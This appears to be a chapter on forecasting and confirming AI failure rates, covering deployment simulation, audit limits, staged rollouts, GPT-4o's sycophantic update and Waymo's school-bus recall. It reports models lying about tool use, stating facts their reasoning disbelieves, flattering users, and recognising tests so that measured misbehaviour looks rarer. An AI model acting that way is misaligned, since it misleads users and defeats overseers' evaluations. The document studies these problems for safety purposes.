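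### Deployment simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how a new model will behave by giving it conversations that people have already had with the old one:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
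3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Another model grades every answer for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of answers that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders score the new model's answers to real users.

If the pharmacy replayed a day's questions this way, roughly ten of them would be about grains, even if no tester had ever thought of grains.

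Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four versions of GPT-5. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about what a tool did. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the results may not hold for those cases.

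The simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common more often than a test that OpenAI already used. That test consisted of real prompts selected because they had caused earlier models to misbehave. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the test in 7. Three of the test's six misses concerned extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0 percent on the prompts about extremist content, so the test predicted no change, although one release raised the real rate about 18-fold. Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the test 16 times.

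Forecasting the rate itself was harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | Previous model's real rate | Forecast | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

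Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast of a behaviour's rate was off by a factor of 1.5 across all the models. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was about as accurate overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same. It came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its large errors offset that advantage. It did better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A developer can't use this difference to decide which forecasts to trust, because nobody knows how much the rates will change until after the release.

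Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, but these didn't clearly beat the assumption of no change. They improved the simulator after the release and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before they looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts were therefore blind, but they were not finished before the release.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the users were the same, so any difference from its real failure rate had to come from the simulator. Most of the largest errors came from the simulator. Without the simulator's errors, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the simulated answers were generated with different software from that used to serve real users, and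 they have since corrected this.

The pharmacy can make this check before a release by replaying yesterday's questions through its current assistant. If the replay produces two overdose recommendations and real customers got ten, a shortfall that large would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. The simulator may be using an older copy of the label database, for example. The pharmacy should find the cause before it trusts a forecast for the new version.

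### The rarest behaviour an audit can find

A grader can count overdoses because somebody has told it what an overdose is. An audit for new kinds of failure needs more examples, since one odd answer among hundreds of thousands is easy to overlook. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. They calculated how rare such a behaviour would have to be to escape them:

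- They assumed that the audit notices any behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample.
- They allowed for up to ten new behaviours and a 5 percent chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5 percent for each.
- A behaviour with an average of 20 occurrences has a 0.5 percent chance of turning up fewer than ten times.
- 20 / 700,000 is about 0.00286 percent, or 1 in 35,000.

The assumption about ten occurrences has had only one real test. When the researchers simulated the GPT-5.1 release retrospectively, the audit found calculator hacking, which was fairly common by then.

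At the pharmacy's starting rate, 700,000 answers would contain seven overdoses on average. This kind of audit might miss them if nobody had thought of overdoses as a failure. If a grader looked for overdoses and found none in 700,000 answers, the rule of three would apply instead and would support a rate below 1 in 233,000. OpenAI gives a similar figure, 1 in 200,000 messages, as the lowest rate its simulations can be expected to measure. The pharmacy would need 7.3 billion answers, or 20 years of traffic, to bring the audit's own limit down to one failure a year. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling.

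### Models that recognise tests

A test will underestimate a model's failure rate if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model cheats in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks, never cheats when it recognises a test, and recognises 99 percent of tests. Testers would measure a rate of 1 in 100,000. Apollo Research gave little weight to GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour for this reason. The problem probably matters less for the pharmacy's unlucky draws, which don't depend on whether the model recognises a test.

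Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the reasoning it had written during the work for statements that somebody was testing its alignment:

| Source of the transcript | GPT-5.2 classed it as a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
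| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% |

The tests were recognizable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests often involved people trying out the model or doing school assignments.

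The last row of the table shows that a model may be able to identify a test when asked, even without mentioning the test during the work. A search of the written reasoning can miss this because it finds only what the model writes down. By both measures, the simulation was close to real use, which is its clearest advantage over invented tests.

Tests of an agent also need realistic tool responses. Since an unreleased agent shouldn't act on live systems, Williams and colleagues had another language model generate the responses. They tried this on about 120,000 programming tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to an agent. A judge model then tried to pick the real transcript from a pair in which the other was simulated. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6 percent of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past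 tool responses and read-only access to the network, the judge chose wrongly 49.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

A pharmacy launching its first assistant has no past conversations to replay. It could start with public ones, as Williams and colleagues did with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on those conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. But few conversations in a general collection are about the maximum dose of a medicine, so the pharmacy would soon need questions from its own customers.

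### Releasing in stages

The simulation replays one answer at a time, so it can't show what customers do after reading the new version's answer. To learn that, the pharmacy has to let some customers use the new version. In a staged release, the operator sends a small share of traffic to the new version and increases the share if nothing goes wrong.

If the pharmacy sends 1 percent of its traffic to the new version for a day, the new version answers 10,000 questions. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of even one overdose is

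*1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 percent*

So a day without an overdose is what the pharmacy should expect even if the new version is no better than the unprotected assistant. If it were twice as bad, the day would still be clean 82 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, the pharmacy would have to wait this long:

| True failure rate | 1% of traffic | 10% of traffic | All traffic |
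|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 hours | 43 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 days | 7 hours | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| One a year at full traffic | 300 years | 30 years | 3 years |

The new version would produce three overdoses on average during the wait, whatever the size of the stage, but a small stage gives people time to react. If complaints take a day to reach the pharmacy, a version that fails once in 1,000 answers would harm up to ten customers at 1 percent of traffic and up to 1,000 at full traffic.

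The length of a stage should depend on the size of the next step. Suppose a stage with *n* requests a day runs for *d* days without a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below 3/(*nd*) at 95 percent confidence. If the next stage has *k* times as much traffic, the number of failures a day is then below

*kn · 3/(nd) = 3k/d*

The size of the first stage does not affect how long the pharmacy has to wait before each increase. After three days without an overdose, a tenfold increase in traffic could bring up to ten overdoses a day. To keep that figure to one a day, the pharmacy needs 30 days without an overdose before each tenfold increase, or six before each doubling. Doubling is quicker, taking 42 days to get from 1 percent to full traffic instead of 60. An assistant that would cause 12 overdoses a year at full traffic has about a 78 percent chance of causing none during those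 42 days.

Each stage has to last longer if the pharmacy misses some of the failures, and six days can't show how the assistant handles a flu season.

The pharmacy can collect evidence faster by first running the new version in the background on all its traffic, while customers still see the old version's answers. This provides a million answers a day at no risk to customers, but it roughly doubles the computing cost and somebody has to grade the answers. When the pharmacy starts showing customers the new answers, it should randomly assign customers to the old or new version over the same period. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Part of this variation may come from changes to the model's standing instructions. A pharmacy that compared this week's new version with last week's old one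 could mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an improvement.

After full release, the pharmacy can test the forecast of 12 overdoses a year, or about one a month. If it finds four in the first month, the forecast is probably wrong, because if it were right, four or more would occur in a month only 1.9 percent of the time. If the pharmacy finds none, it has learned very little.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

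Staged tests also miss failures when they measure the wrong thing. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw the update three days later and took about a day to restore the old version.

The behaviour was common enough for ordinary users to notice over a weekend, so the sample size was not the problem. OpenAI had tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided a release measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update because the results were good. In its review the following month, the company said that this had been the wrong decision. It also suspected that new training rewards based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed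 to the flattery.

The pharmacy could easily repeat this mistake. Customers in pain may rate an assistant higher if it lets them take another tablet. The pharmacy has to count overdoses during each stage and decide beforehand how many would make it stop the release.

### Evidence that expires with an update

Because of retraining's side effects, the pharmacy has to collect some of its evidence again after an update:

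| Evidence | After the model changes |
|---|---|
| Tests of the dose check and the label table | Still valid, because that code hasn't changed |
| Collected questions and known failures | Still useful, but the pharmacy must run them again |
| The model's failure rate and its months of clean running | Start again |
| A filter's miss rate, and the share of misses that two filters have in common | Measure again, because the new model may word its mistakes differently |
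| A probe that reads the model's internal activity | Retrain, because the same numbers may now mean something else |

New instructions or a new search tool can change the answers as much as a new model does. If the pharmacy rents its model, it should ask the supplier to keep the version fixed and to warn it before any change. Otherwise its evidence may become outdated without anyone at the pharmacy knowing.

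### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign, is out. In September 2025 a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, the car turned across the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove away down the other side. The agency opened an investigation on October 17, when Waymo's software was driving about two million miles a week.

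Most of the known incidents happened in Austin, Texas. In a letter to Waymo that November, the city's school district, Austin ISD, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after November 5, when Waymo wrote that software updates were in place. Waymo did not finish installing the update until November 17, so some of the cars in those five incidents may not have had it yet.

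Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the company's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software then classified some cars waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and they drove on to clear the road. The feature had not caused this problem before, but that record was no longer good evidence of how it would behave once engineers had changed a different part of the system.

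Waymo doesn't say in the report whether the new prediction method is a learned model, and it doesn't describe the predictions as wrong. Its remedy was to change which goal comes first, so that a car stays where it is for a stopped school bus even if it seems to be in the way. By this account, the problem was how two parts of the system worked together, and engineers could have made the same mistake with written rules alone.

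On November 24, the head of the regulator's defects office asked in an email whether Waymo would stop driving in Austin while children travel to and from school, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company declined. Waymo believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. On December 10 it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received the update by then. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

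The violations continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin total had reached 24 by the middle of January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends improvements, has published its preliminary findings on one of them. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) sets out the events of January 12:

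1. A Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students.
2. The car sent a question to Waymo's remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. A remote worker in Michigan answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out.
4. The car drove past the bus. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed it.

This failure differed from the one in the recall report. The car had stopped correctly and requested help, and a worker gave it the wrong answer. The preliminary findings don't explain why. The worker may have had a poor view of the bus or answered too quickly. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the board has since added an incident from March 25 to its investigation. Koopman,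 in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports NHTSA's latest finding that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. NHTSA will investigate what caused those later incidents.

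That finding shows that the update did not end the violations, but the update may still have reduced them. The behaviour in Waymo's report began in September 2025, about two months before the update was complete, while the regulator has had nearly a year since the update to find later incidents. Even if the update had halved the rate, most incidents could still have come after it.

Settling the matter requires knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after the update. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for every vehicle, along with a description of what its remote staff do. Neither the number of encounters nor the total number of incidents is public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the regulator's filing marks the incident totals as confidential.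 Senator Markey's office asked seven companies that operate self-driving vehicles, including Waymo, how often remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say.

### Confirming a repair

Suppose a car passes a stopped school bus illegally once in 1,000 encounters, and engineers then install a repair. If the repair did nothing, the chance of *n* encounters in a row without a violation is 0.999ⁿ:

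| Clean encounters since the repair | Chance of this if the repair did nothing |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,000 | 14% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 4,600 | 1% |

The engineers therefore need about 3,000 encounters without a failure before they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is now below 1 in 1,000. Even that would show only that the repair helped. To be equally confident of a tenfold improvement, they need about 30,000.

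If the number of encounters per week stays about the same, weeks can be counted instead. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, Austin would have seen three in two school weeks on average, so two weeks without a violation would have been enough to suggest some improvement. But the district's total rose by five between its November letter and mid-January. Holidays left about five school weeks in that period, and the old rate would have produced 7.5 violations on average. If the rate hadn't changed, there would still be a 24 percent chance of five or fewer, so these counts are only weak evidence that the update helped.

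More recent evidence favours Waymo, which has had no citations since March, according to a statement that Bot Mutiny quotes but could not verify. If the statement is complete, Waymo went about 20 school weeks without a citation from April to early November. That puts the rate below 0.15 a week at 95 percent confidence, compared with about 1.7 a week in the autumn of 2025. This would be a large improvement if the cars still meet as many school buses and the authorities are as quick to issue citations. Some violations don't lead to a citation, including the first one that Waymo traced to the August release, which happened on September 22, 2025. Waymo has also had months to change its software again, so the clean record can't show that the November 2025 update was enough.

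A run without violations also depends on every cause of the failure, including those nobody repaired. Suppose half of the violations come from the software and half from wrong answers by remote staff. A perfect software repair would cut the rate from 1 in 1,000 encounters to 1 in 2,000. The next 3,000 encounters would still have a 78 percent chance of including a violation, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the repair had failed. They should sort the violations by cause and judge each repair by the violations it was meant to prevent.

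Engineers can speed this up by replaying every known violation with the new software, as a programmer reruns a regression test, along with thousands of other recorded encounters with stopped buses. But a replay of January 12 would also need a simulated remote worker who sometimes gives the wrong answer. If the simulated worker is always right, the replay will show no violation even if cars still commit violations on the road.

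The pharmacy needs more correct answers in a row after a repair if the request rarely failed before it. The question about grains failed every time, so one correct answer to the same wording shows that something has changed, and a few dozen rewordings will show whether the repair is too narrow. A confusing question that failed once in 1,000 tries needs 3,000 correct answers in a row, and an ordinary one that failed once in 100,000 needs 300,000.
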